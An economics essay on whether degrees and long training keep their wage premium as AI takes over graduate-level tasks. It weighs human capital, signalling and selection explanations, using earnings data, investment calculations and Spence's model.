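# Whether long formal education keeps its value when machines can do the work it trains people for

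## Why graduates earn more: skill, signal and selection

People who stay longer in school and university earn more, on average, than people who leave early. The pattern holds in both rich and poor countries, and *Human Capital Revisited* (Becker, 1994) cites evidence from more than a hundred of them. In rich countries it helps to explain why people spend so long in education. A surgeon or a research scientist may spend over twenty years in classrooms and training posts before earning a full salary. AI systems can now do much of the reading, writing, calculation and programming that such an education prepares people for, and it is no longer obvious that the higher earnings will last.

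Whether a degree keeps its value depends on why employers pay graduates more. If college gives graduates knowledge that makes them more productive, a machine that supplies it cheaply could wipe out the extra pay, or raise it if the knowledge helps people direct the machine. If employers value the diploma as a sign of talents they cannot see, the content of the courses matters little, and a degree raises pay for as long as employers need to tell applicants apart and the diploma helps them do it. If graduates would have earned more anyway, the pay gap will follow the market value of their talents, and it is no reason to enrol.

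### The size of the gap

In the third quarter of 2026, the median American aged 25 or over who worked full time and had a high-school diploma but no college earned $993 a week. The median for those with at least a bachelor's degree was $1,752, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Pay generally rises further with longer training. The Bureau's *Education pays* puts the 2024 weekly median at $1,543 for a bachelor's degree, $1,840 for a master's, $2,278 for a doctorate and $2,363 for a professional degree, the category that covers medicine and law.

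The college wage premium is the gap between the average pay of college graduates and that of high-school graduates. Economists usually state it in log points, which are hundredths of a unit of the natural logarithm. The ratio of the two medians, 1,752 to 993, has a natural logarithm of about 0.57, so the gap between them is 57 log points. A log point is close to one percent for small differences (5 log points is 5.1 percent), but 57 log points is a gap of 76 percent. Log points are useful because they add up. A premium that rises by ten log points and then falls by ten returns to its original level, which is not true of percentages.

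Although degree holders earn more on average, many earn less than many high-school graduates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* shows that in the second quarter of 2026 the best-paid quarter of high-school graduates earned $1,439 a week or more, while the worst-paid quarter of degree holders earned $1,212 or less. The premium also changes over time. According to Becker, it stayed between 40 and 50 percent in the United States until the early 1960s, rose during that decade, then fell sharply in the 1970s, when some economists began to worry about "overeducated Americans". In the 1980s it climbed to its highest level in fifty years.

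### Three explanations, two of which people confuse

Human capital is knowledge and skill that make a worker more productive and that people can build up through schooling or practice. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) set out the first general theory of it. Becker treated a year of study as an investment, in which the student bears a cost now, mostly in lost wages, and earns more later. On-the-job training and medical care count as investments too. Human capital also includes skills outside the syllabus, such as turning up on time and finishing assigned work, if college teaches them. It includes a general ability to cope with new technology, which some economists regard as the most durable thing schools teach.

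Signalling is getting a credential that takes money, time or effort in order to show employers an ability they cannot see directly. Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which compares hiring a stranger to buying a lottery ticket. The employer does not know how productive the applicant will be, and may not find out for some time, so goes by what is visible, including education. Spence argued that a diploma is informative only if able people can get it with less money, time or effort than others. Otherwise everyone would make the same choice about getting one, and employers would learn nothing from it. Students need not intend to signal; they only have to notice that employers pay more to people with diplomas. Kenneth Arrow proposed a similar model in the same year, describing higher education as a "screening device" that sorts people without improving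 them. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduces the main passages in *What Arrow Said About Education in 1973*.

Selection is the part of graduates' higher pay that they would have earned without the degree, because more able people study longer. Even if employers knew how able each person was and based pay on that, ignoring diplomas, graduates would still earn more on average.

The common remark that education signals ability rather than causing it can mean either signalling or selection. Even Becker did not separate the two. He first described "credentialism", his name for the rival to human capital theory, as the view that degrees convey information about people's underlying abilities, which is signalling. In the next sentence he gave as its extreme version the view that graduates earn more because more productive students go on to college, which on its own would be selection.

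### Two people of equal ability

A thought experiment separates skill, signal and selection. Anna and Ben are equally able at eighteen, where ability means all their useful traits, including intelligence, diligence and ease with people. Anna takes a degree, but an illness in the family prevents Ben from doing so. In their labour market, the average graduate earns $1,500 a week and the average non-graduate about $1,000.

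Suppose first that everyone can produce $1,000 worth of work a week at eighteen and that college adds $500 to that. Anna, who went to college, then earns $1,500 a week, and Ben, who didn't, earns $1,000. It hardly matters whether employers can see how productive each person is, because those who can't still know that college adds $500 and pay graduates accordingly.

Now suppose that college doesn't make anyone more productive. Able people produce $1,500 worth of work a week and others $1,000, and nearly all the able people go to college while hardly any of the others do. Anna and Ben are both able, but only Anna goes to college. If employers can see ability, they offer both of them $1,500, and graduates earn more on average only because more of them are able, which is selection. If employers cannot see ability, they use the diploma as a signal of it. They offer Anna $1,500 and Ben about $1,000,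 the going rate for people without a degree, although he would produce as much as she would.

A statistician comparing average pay would find a gap of roughly $500 in each of these worlds, so even accurate official earnings figures cannot show which one Americans live in. The worlds differ in the return on Anna's decision. The private return is what schooling adds to the student's own pay, and the social return is what it adds to total output. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, define the value of the signal as the private return minus the social return.

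| | Anna's weekly pay | Ben's weekly pay | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College adds skill | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| College adds nothing, employers see ability (selection) | $1,500 | $1,500 | none | none |
| College adds nothing, employers cannot see ability (signalling) | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 | close to none |

The last entry is "close to none" rather than "none" because sorting can raise output by getting the right people into the right jobs. Spence granted this but added that once a credential already separates people, making it harder to get uses up resources without improving the sorting. Caplan, in *Two Educational Heresies*, guesses that the sorting would work about as well if everyone got half as much education.

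Caplan also argues that different explanations should concern different people. Selection should worry students, because it leads bright people to overestimate what a degree will do for them. Signalling should worry taxpayers, who may be subsidising a competition for rank among job applicants. Students can ignore signalling, because the extra pay is real whatever the reason for it. That advice suits a stable economy. Once machines change what employers need, students have to ask why the degree pays, because employers may stop paying for knowledge at a different time from when they stop paying for what a degree signals about a graduate.

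Real labour markets lie somewhere between these pure cases. Employers see part of a worker's ability at the interview and more of it later, so Ben's pay should catch up with Anna's as they learn. Economists call this employer learning. Arrow doubted that employers learn much, since no manager can isolate one person's contribution to a complex production process. He also rejected the extreme version of the screening model and thought that professional schools and science courses clearly teach skills the market values. Becker accepted that credentialism exists but thought its role was minor, arguing that a firm would learn far more about a teenager from six years of work than from six more years of schooling. This is a fair objection to pure signalling, but it does not apply to selection. Using Norwegian data, Aryal and colleagues estimate that the return to schooling is 70 percent productivity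 and 30 percent signal.

### The Mincer equation

Most measurement starts from an equation that Jacob Mincer (1974), in *The Human Capital Earnings Function*, derived from the theory of investment in skill:

ln Y = a + rS + bX − cX² + u

Y is a person's pay and ln is the natural logarithm. S is years of schooling and X is years of work experience. Researchers usually have to estimate X as age minus years of schooling minus the age at which school starts. The constant a is the log pay of someone with no schooling or experience. The coefficient b is the rate at which pay grows at the start of a career, and c measures how that growth slows over the years. The term u covers everything else, including luck, the choice of employer, and any ability the researcher has not measured.

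The coefficient r is the return to schooling, the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more year of education. The rise is proportional because Mincer measured the cost of that year, for a student who pays no fees, as a year's lost earnings. If pay is then higher by a fraction r for the rest of a long career, the student earns a yearly return of r on that cost.

Mincer fitted the equation to the 1959 earnings of about 28,700 white American men outside farming. With schooling as the only explanatory variable, r was 0.070, and schooling explained only 7 percent of the variation in log earnings. Adding experience raised r to 0.107 and the share explained to 28.5 percent. The first estimate of r was too low because men who had studied longer had worked for fewer years than others of the same age, which hid part of their gain from schooling.

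Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026) estimate in *The returns to education in Arkansas* that pay in the state rises by 9.5 to 10.4 percent per year of schooling. With r at 0.10, one more year of education multiplies the national high-school median of $993 a week by e to the power 0.10, or 1.105, giving $1,097. Four more years multiply it by e to the power 0.40, or 1.49, giving about $1,481, or some $25,000 more a year for a worker with the same experience. The official figure for graduates is higher, at $1,752, partly because it includes people with master's degrees and doctorates.

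Heckman, Lochner and Todd, in *Fifty Years of Mincer Earnings Regressions*, found that American data from 1940 and 1950 gave the equation some support, but data from later decades did not fit it. They also warn that a true rate of return must account for tuition and taxes. A deeper problem is that r alone cannot show whether Anna earns more because of skill or selection. If abler people study longer and ability is not measured, the equation counts the effect of their ability on earnings as a return to schooling.

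Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters. Caplan, in *Correcting For Ability Bias By Measuring Ability*, reports that the estimated return falls by about 40 percent once the researcher controls for IQ in an American survey, and cites a 1995 study by McKinley Blackburn and David Neumark with the same result. Griliches (1977) had argued that the uncorrected estimate need not be too high. Able eighteen-year-olds give up better wages by staying in school, for example, and errors in recorded schooling push the estimate down. Researchers have since looked for events, such as a rise in the school-leaving age, that made some people study longer whatever their ability. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, in *Causal returns to education*, review 191 estimates from 54 countries and find that such studies put the return to schooling at about 10 percent a year on average, usually above the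 plain Mincer estimate. These results are strong evidence against the idea that selection explains most of the gap. But they describe the people whom the reform kept in school, who may gain more than most. They also do not rule out signalling, because an employer who sees the extra schooling does not usually know that a change in the law produced it.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

How a machine affects any of these returns depends on which parts of a job it can do. A job is a bundle of tasks, such as drafting a contract or calming an anxious client. A lawyer who spends half the week drafting and half advising can hand the drafting to a machine and advise twice as many people. The machine replaces the lawyer in drafting and makes an hour of advising worth more. Whether the lawyer's pay then rises depends on whether clients want that much more advice and how many other people can give it.

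American banks kept hiring tellers after cash machines took over counting money, and economists often cite this as proof that automation need not eliminate jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts this account but adds that teller jobs fell by two-thirds after banking moved to smartphones in the 2010s. The remaining tellers might be selling investment products on commission, which is a different job from cashing cheques even though the title is the same.

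*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) stresses that pay can also rise while the return to schooling falls. If AI lifted the high-school median from $993 to $1,300 and the graduate median from $1,752 to $2,000, both groups would earn more, but the gap between them would shrink from 57 log points to 43.

Graduates have more to gain or lose from AI than other workers because they tend to work in occupations more exposed to it. Economists define AI exposure as how far the tasks or abilities in an occupation overlap with what AI can do. *Beyond the hype* (Inafuku and Bond-Smith, 2026) cites a US Treasury analysis in which fewer than one in ten workers in the least exposed occupations has a bachelor's degree, compared with more than half in the most exposed. Barbers and firefighters rank low, while tax preparers and computer hardware engineers rank high. Inafuku and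 Bond-Smith expect AI to replace people mainly in routine, standardised tasks and to help them in work that depends on judgment. Exposure measures only the overlap, so a tax preparer and an engineer with similar scores could fare very differently.

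## The argument that long education will stop paying

The argument that long education will stop paying assumes that AI will replace most graduates rather than help them. Its supporters usually give it in a sentence or two, but it needs five premises:

1. Graduates earn more because their training lets them do certain tasks that other people cannot do.
2. Machines will do those tasks more cheaply than graduates.
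3. Employers will then pay people less for doing them.
4. Nothing else that a degree brings will make up for the lost pay.
5. Training takes longer than the machines need to catch up, so students give up years of wages for a skill that has lost its price by the time they graduate.

If all five are true, people who start long training now will not earn back what it costs them.

Premise 1 is a narrow form of human capital theory. It counts specific skills, such as drafting a contract or reading a scan, and leaves out the diploma's value as a signal and the general ability to learn new work. Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because a graduate who hands part of the job to a machine may earn more for the rest, as a lawyer freed from drafting might. Premise 3 holds only if the machine covers most of the job or customers want little more of the work that remains. Premise 4 must account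 for everything else a degree brings, including the signal, practice in working with people and, in medicine and law, the legal right to practise.

### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and has a doctorate in AI, made this argument in an August 2025 interview with Business Insider. He relied mainly on timing (premise 5). According to Entrepreneur, he expected most of AI's problems, including its use in robots, to be solved within the five to seven years that a PhD takes. He also relied on premises 1 and 2 in his case against medical degrees. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, quotes him calling what medical students learn "so outdated and based on memorization", which implies that their training consists largely of facts a machine can supply. According to Fore, his case against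 law degrees rests only on how long they take.

Tarifi would still accept a doctorate for people "obsessed with the field", Al-Sibai reports in *Founder of Google's Generative AI Team Says Don't Even Bother*. Such people presumably want more from it than pay. He also suggested AI for biology, which is at an early stage, so machines may take longer to catch up there. And he told Fore that people will thrive through "agency, emotional awareness, and strong human bonds" rather than credentials. He therefore accepts that some human qualities will keep their value, and premise 4 holds in his version only because he does not think universities teach them. His forecast has no wage data behind it, and nobody can check it against a PhD begun when he spoke until 2030 at the earliest.

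Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, disagrees with him about premise 4, even though Frey's well-known 2013 paper estimated that automation could put nearly half of American jobs at risk. In a January 2026 interview reported in Angelo (2026), *Why a college degree is still worthwhile*, Frey named three things that college teaches and AI lacks: handling complex social interactions, creativity, and coping with environments that keep changing. He does expect pay for knowledge work to come under pressure, but for a reason that doesn't depend on premise 2. If AI makes the work easier, he argues, employers will move it to places where labour is cheaper, such as India or the Philippines, and American graduates will lose out to other people who use AI. Frey's defence is weakest where it links these skills to college. He cites classroom discussion and debate as training for creativity, but someone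 who spent the same four years selling or nursing would also get better at dealing with people, and would earn a wage meanwhile.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts parts of the argument but rejects its conclusion. Fore quotes him comparing GPT-5, the company's 2025 model, to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", which supports premise 2. *Stanford dropout Sam Altman says college is 'not working great'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he said in July 2025 that his own child would "probably not" go to college. In the same interview, he dismissed the idea that AI makes education useless and compared AI to the calculator, a tool that helps people think better. If he is right, premise 3 is false. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026) reports that he more recently told technology interns that college should be shorter. Altman and Tarifi both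 founded AI companies and have a commercial interest in high estimates of what AI can do, but this gives Altman no obvious reason to defend education.

Krishnamurthi (2026), a computing professor, gives a more detailed reply in *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*. He argues that AI works best for people who already know a subject well, because long practice has taught them to notice errors, and that students should go to college to acquire the same depth. The aim, he writes, is "to emerge as close to middle-aged as possible". On this view, trained judgment becomes worth more when a machine produces the drafts, which challenges premise 3. His evidence is the enthusiasm of experienced programmers and academics, who acquired their depth before the tools existed. It does not show what employers will pay for a 22-year-old's knowledge, and the value of catching errors will fall if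 the models make fewer of them.

### AI at graduate-level work

The second of the five premises has gained the most support during 2026. AI systems have solved difficult open problems in mathematics, and they now match or beat experts at parts of the work that a research doctorate prepares people for.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can plan research as well as experts. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. On average, the best human attempt at each problem took 2.3 times as much computing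 time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025.

The costs are directly relevant to premises 2 and 3. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly salary. An employer who wanted only this service would have little reason to pay a person much more than $282 for it.

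But a researcher does more than this. Every problem came with a quick, reliable score, which research problems usually lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones, so the test does not show that people were more original. The test also did not require choosing which problem to work on.

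Hall and Myers (*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, 2026) did test that choice in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the leading political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing the source of either. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released since January 2026 to his. They rated the models' questions as less valuable than Snyder's. A proposal is easier to perfect than a finished paper, whose author had to make the design work with real data. The human graders also disagreed about which questions were good, so the lower ratings for the models' questions are hard to interpret.

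*IdeaTaste*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientists Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), found a similar weakness. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on specific ideas. This comparison is only a rough measure of quality, since a good idea that nobody published would score badly. Still, premise 2 looks true for designing and running a study but doubtful for choosing which study to do.

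### What a degree costs and returns

If premise 2 holds and the only doubt is when it will affect pay, the argument becomes a question about an investment. The unit here is one year's pay for someone with a high-school diploma, about $52,000 at the median of $993 a week. The student studies for four years, then works for forty, and discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so $103 next year is worth about $100 today.

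Four years of forgone pay cost 3.8 units before tuition, slightly less than 4 because later pay is discounted. If graduates earn 60 percent more than high-school graduates throughout their careers, they gain 0.6 units a year, or 24 units over forty years. Discounted to the start of study, that gain is worth 12.4 units, more than three times the forgone pay.

Now suppose that every year, from the first year of study on, there is a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out the premium for good. Two formulas cover both cases:

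Cost = (1 − e^(−dn)) / d

Value of premium = p × e^(−(d + h)n) × (1 − e^(−(d + h)T)) / (d + h)

Here n is the years of study, T the years of work afterwards, d the discount rate, p the premium and h the yearly chance that the premium vanishes. This chance adds to the discount rate. The premium survives for t years with probability e^(−ht), and a payment t years away is worth e^(−dt) times the same payment today. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(d + h)t). So with d at 3 percent and h at 10 percent, the student should discount the premium at 13 percent. The student should still discount the wages given up during study at 3 percent, because they are lost whether or not the premium lasts.

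The premium is then worth 2.7 units, less than the 3.8 it costs. Its value equals its cost when h is about 7 percent, which means a roughly even chance that the premium will be gone within ten years of enrolment.

These inputs are illustrative, and the break-even chance depends on them. The 60 percent premium is lower than the 76 percent gap between the official medians, which also reflects selection into college and the pay of people with advanced degrees. If each year of college adds 10 percent to pay, as the causal studies reviewed by Patrinos and Psacharopoulos find on average, the premium is 49 percent and the break-even chance falls to about 6 percent. With the original premium and tuition of $15,000 a year, it falls to between 5 and 6 percent. The calculation also ignores taxes and the growth of pay with experience. Nobody has measured h, but a student can compare the break-even figure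 with a personal forecast.

The risk that the wage premium will disappear hurts long training most. At a risk of 10 percent a year, the chance that the premium still exists at graduation is 67 percent after four years of study and 45 percent after eight. Assuming the same retirement age, a four-year course would then need a premium of 83 percent to cover the lost wages, and an eight-year course would need about 264 percent. Without the risk, they would need 18 and 41 percent. The greater risk to long training is the soundest part of Tarifi's warning about medicine and doctorates, although many doctors in training and doctoral students receive some pay, which lowers the cost.

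Premise 5 is stricter than the argument requires. A student who knew exactly when the premium would end would break even on a four-year degree only if the premium lasted until about twelve years after enrolment. So the degree would be a poor investment even if machines took seven years after graduation to catch up.

### Students who leave over short forecasts

A few students have acted on much shorter forecasts. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in the university's AI safety club, explained their reasoning in 2025. He estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence, was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, quotes him saying that for someone whose career is about to be automated, each year of college is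 "one year subtracted from your short career".

His conclusion follows from his forecast, but the forecast is disputed. If all wages end six years after enrolment, a graduate collects the premium for two years, which is worth about 1.0 unit against a cost of 3.8. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in the same article, called AGI within five years "extremely unlikely". The article's main subject, Alice Blair, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a reason unrelated to the size of the premium. She feared that AGI would kill everyone before she could graduate.

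People who train researchers have since taken up the question. DeepTech深科技's Chinese article *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* ("If AGI arrives within three years, is a PhD still worth doing?", 2026) discusses a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* reports that in November 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown advised promising students to join AI laboratories before finishing their degrees, because people hired before graduating had done exceptionally well. For a student with such an offer, study costs far more than the 3.8 units in the example. Fore mentions a doctoral student at Chicago who left for a "high six-figure" salary. At $600,000 a year, each further year of study would cost nearly twelve units instead of one, and leaving could make sense even if the premium lasted.

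There is no sign that students are leaving higher education in general. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts American undergraduate enrolment up 0.6 percent on the year and doctoral enrolment down 0.5 percent. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7 percent, but The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists the cost of study and new limits on federal graduate loans among the pressures on enrolment, along with uncertainty about AI in technical fields. Students seem to be changing subjects more than leaving. Computing lost 12.4 percent of its undergraduates at four-year colleges, while health subjects gained 6.2 percent. The growth in health is not what Tarifi's advice about medicine would produce. Stillman (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers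 Over AI*, reports the same tendency from an August survey. These shifts may in time change wages in those fields.

Opinions about college have changed much more than behaviour. Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, cites a Gallup poll in which 31 percent of Americans called college "very important", down from 70 percent in 2013. Enrolment figures reflect what students or their parents expect from a degree, but cannot show whether they are right.

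### Three objections

The calculation supports the pessimists only if the premium can disappear completely and nothing else changes. Three objections relax these assumptions, and the table shows the effect of each when the yearly chance of a loss is 10 percent.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | Cost of study | Value of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| AI also cuts the pay forgone by a quarter | 5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
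| The premium halves instead of vanishing | 3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 30 percent of the premium does not depend on tasks | 1 and 4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

If AI reduces what an eighteen-year-old can earn, training costs less in lost wages, and premise 5 is somewhat weaker even if the machines arrive when predicted. If those wages fall by a quarter during the four years of study and the later premium stays the same, the break-even chance rises from about 7 to nearly 10 percent a year. Students respond to this cost. Barshay notes that American enrolment surged between 2008 and 2011, when jobs were scarce, and fell as the job market recovered.

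The objection is probably stronger for postgraduate study than for a first degree. People without degrees tend to work in the occupations least exposed to AI, so their pay may hold up while graduate pay falls. Someone who chooses law school over a junior office job gives up a wage that AI is more likely to cut.

The second objection is that machines will lower the pay for graduates' tasks, but not to the level of high-school pay. Suppose there is the same 10 percent chance each year that AI cuts the graduate premium, but a smaller premium remains for the rest of the career. The degree then breaks even if the remaining premium is only about 6 or 7 percent. Even if the cut came on the day of enrolment, a lasting premium of 18 percent would cover the forgone pay. Tuition of $15,000 a year raises these thresholds to about 13 and 24 percent. So the pessimists need a strong form of premise 3, in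 which graduates lose nearly all of their advantage. Wage data showing that the premium had slipped by a few points would be consistent with their argument but fall far short of establishing it.

The third objection is that part of the premium never depended on the tasks. If that part is a signal of ability, premise 1 is wrong about why employers pay it, and premise 4 fails as long as they keep paying it. The table uses the estimate by Aryal and colleagues that 30 percent of the return to schooling in Norway is signal, on the assumption that this share outlasts the rest. The signal might become more valuable. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *how do i plan my life* suggests that as AI raises everyone's performance on work tests, employers will find the tests less informative and rely more on degrees. The signal could also weaken if AI lets weaker students earn the same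 diplomas. A general ability to adapt to new technology would also support the objection, provided that schooling teaches it, but Altman attributes fluency with new tools to growing up with them.

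## The reply that a degree is a signal of ability

Aryal and colleagues estimate that the signal accounts for 30 percent of graduates' extra pay in Norway. If it accounted for most of that pay, employers would mainly be paying for abilities that graduates had before they enrolled. A machine that could do everything on the syllabus would then supply little of what employers were paying for, so a degree could keep most of its value even if every skill it taught became useless.

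Latin and Greek seem to have served as a signal of ability in choosing the British officials who governed India. In 1833 Parliament debated a plan to fill junior posts in the East India Company, which then ruled much of the country, by competitive examination. Critics objected that examinations in Latin, Greek and mathematics did not show what young men would be like in later life. The politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay replied, in a speech printed in his *Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*, that whatever a country chooses to teach, the students who master it will generally be the most acute, industrious and ambitious. He said that even if universities taught astrology, the student who cast better horoscopes would usually be the better man for the job.

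That plan never took effect, and open competition for posts in India began only in the 1850s, but classicists then did well in it. Ellis (2023), in *The Indian Civil Service, Classical Studies, and an Education in Empire, 1890–1914*, reports that Oxford's classics course produced nearly half of the successful candidates between 1892 and 1914. But her account weakens the example. The examiners thought Roman history useful preparation for governing a province and set a question on Roman provincial administration every year. Ellis also argues that they raised the marks for classics to favour upper-class British candidates as competition from Indians grew. Latin may have kept its value partly because it taught something relevant and partly because it kept rivals out.

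### Caplan's case

Caplan (2018), in *The Case against Education*, applies Macaulay's reasoning to modern schools and colleges. He argues that education mainly certifies intelligence, work ethic and conformity. He accepts that most jobs need literacy and numeracy, but says that few graduates use higher mathematics, foreign languages, history or the arts at work. He lectures on subjects such as the economics of the Mafia, and thinks his lectures prepare students only for the job of economics professor. Yet a student who fails a required course cannot graduate, and employers in banking or sales may then refuse an interview. Caplan thinks this happens because passing his course takes many of the same qualities as doing well at work. In his view, employers pay for "the preexisting traits you reveal by mastering" useless subjects.

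If a degree signals traits such as intelligence and diligence, employers could presumably look for those traits sooner. In 2012, a commenter on one of Caplan's posts on the economics site Econlib pointed out that firms could use school grades and admission-test scores to hire the best students four years earlier. Since they generally don't, the commenter concluded that college must teach something valuable. That doesn't follow, because a test can measure intelligence in an afternoon but diligence takes longer to prove. *The Case against Education* notes that employers can't expect candid answers if they ask applicants about their work ethic. Four years of passing dull courses is better evidence of diligence.

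Caplan wrote before today's language models, and he uses the signaling argument to attack public spending on education, not to reassure students. It should reassure them only if employers keep paying extra for the traits a degree signals. In Spence's model, the value and length of a degree both depend on the difference in output between more and less able people.

### Spence's model with numbers

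Spence imagined two groups of workers. Low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2, whatever their schooling. A unit of schooling costs a low-ability person 1 and a high-ability person 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Employers cannot see ability. They believe only high-ability people will complete R units of schooling, so they pay 2 to anyone who has completed them and 1 to everyone else.

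Nobody gains by studying for longer than R or by stopping partway, so each person chooses between R units and none. Their choices bear out the employers' belief if two conditions hold:

Low-ability people stay out: 2 − R < 1, so R > 1

High-ability people enrol: 2 − R/2 > 1, so R < 2

If employers require 1.5 units of schooling for a wage of 2, a low-ability person who met the requirement would keep 0.5 after the cost of study, and would do better with no schooling and a wage of 1. A high-ability person would keep 1.25, and would do better by studying. Employers then find that graduates produce 2 and others produce 1, as they expected, so they have no reason to change their offers. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which able people take the credential and others do not, so employers can tell them apart.

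A requirement outside the range would not separate able people from low-ability people. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, low-ability people would keep 1.2 by enrolling, so everyone would enrol and graduates would be no better than average. If employers asked for 2.5 units, even able people would keep only 0.75, so nobody would enrol.

The model assumes only that study is easier for able people, so the subject could be Latin or astrology. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a modern version of the model for a market in which workers apply for contracts. Before language models arrived, employers there were willing to pay a good deal more for workers who sent strong signals. This is evidence that signaling works in real hiring, though a written application takes much less time and money than a degree.

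### What happens when AI changes the gap

Both limits on the requirement R depend only on the gap g between what the two groups produce. If low-ability people earn w and high-ability people earn w + g, low-ability people stay out when R > g and high-ability people enrol when R < 2g. Neither condition includes w, so the same requirement would still work if AI raised everyone's output by the same amount.

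Now suppose that AI helps weaker workers most, raising their output from 1 to 2.75 while able workers go from 2 to 3. Everyone produces more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.25, so a requirement of between 0.25 and 0.5 units is enough to separate the groups. A fall of this size is plausible. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI closed 75 percent of the performance gap between people with more and less formal education.

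The table converts these figures into years by counting a four-year degree as 1.5 units, the middle of Spence's original range. It assumes the requirement stays in the middle of the range as the gap changes.

| Output gap and graduates' extra pay | Units of schooling that separate the groups | Length of degree | Able person's gain after the cost of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | between 2 and 4 | 8 years | 0.50 |
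| 1 | between 1 and 2 | 4 years | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | between 0.25 and 0.5 | 1 year | 0.06 |
| 0 | none | none | none |

A four-year degree can still tell able people from less able people while the gap stays between 0.75 and 1.5. If the gap falls below 0.75, the degree costs able people more than it adds to their pay. If AI helps able people most and the gap rises above 1.5, low-ability people find it worthwhile to enrol too, and employers have to ask for longer study to tell the groups apart. AI may also make coursework easier for weaker students, which would lengthen degrees too. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds that able people must produce a stronger signal when others can imitate them more easily.

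Employers may not switch to a shorter degree when the gap shrinks. If they kept asking for four years, able people would stop enrolling, and employers would pay everyone an average wage. Employers would then see no new graduates whose work might change their minds, and Spence showed that such an outcome can be stable. To change it, someone would have to offer a shorter course and persuade employers that it was hard enough to show ability.

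Graduates' extra pay equals the gap, so when the gap falls by three quarters, so does the premium, even though the courses are the same and employers trust the diploma as much as ever. The signalling reply therefore holds if machines supply the skills colleges teach, but not if they supply the ability that students bring with them. If the gap closed completely, even a perfectly reliable diploma would earn its holder no extra pay, because ability would no longer affect what a worker produced.

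Employers may also start paying for a different kind of ability. Spence noted that education can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because studying may be easier for people with some talents than for people with others. If AI did most of the analysis in a consulting firm, the firm might need people who can win a client's trust. Such people could earn far more than others, but a mathematics degree would not identify them. Of the traits on Caplan's list, AI competes most directly with intelligence. A degree might remain useful as evidence of work ethic, if employers still need diligent people once machines do the dull work.

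### If employers can see ability

As a signal, however, schooling has no value if employers can see ability. The able workers in Spence's example would then earn 2 with or without schooling, so 1.5 units of it would cost them 0.75 and bring no gain.

Under selection, AI could widen or narrow the pay gap between graduates and others, but this would have no bearing on whether to enrol. A student who concluded from the gap that college was still worth the money would be wrong, because the degree added nothing to pay before AI and would add nothing after it. The theory does not explain why able people would study at all. Caplan notes in his 2012 Econlib table that pure selection would look the same in the data as people going to college because they enjoy it.

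Because employers see only part of a worker's ability, selection and signalling can operate together. In Caplan's 2012 table, selection accounts for half of the pay gap and signalling for 40 percent. If employers found better ways to judge applicants, selection would account for more of the gap, and students would have less reason to enrol. AI laboratories that recruit promising students before they graduate may already have found such ways to judge a few people.

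Graetz (2023), in *Imperfect Signals*, used American survey data to estimate how many people would get a college degree if employers knew exactly how productive everyone was. The estimate depends heavily on how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers. If they could do so freely, the share of people with a degree would fall from 26 percent to 1 percent. Under the more usual assumption that the two groups are imperfect substitutes, it would fall only to between 21 and 25 percent, so most people who now get degrees would still get them.

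### Who loses when a degree stops paying

If Spence's two groups are equally large and the degree disappears, employers can no longer tell people apart, so they pay everyone the average, 1.5. Low-ability people gain 0.5. High-ability people lose 0.5 in pay but save 0.75 in study, so they gain 0.25. Total output stays the same. The degree had lasted only because any high-ability person who gave it up alone would have been paid 1.

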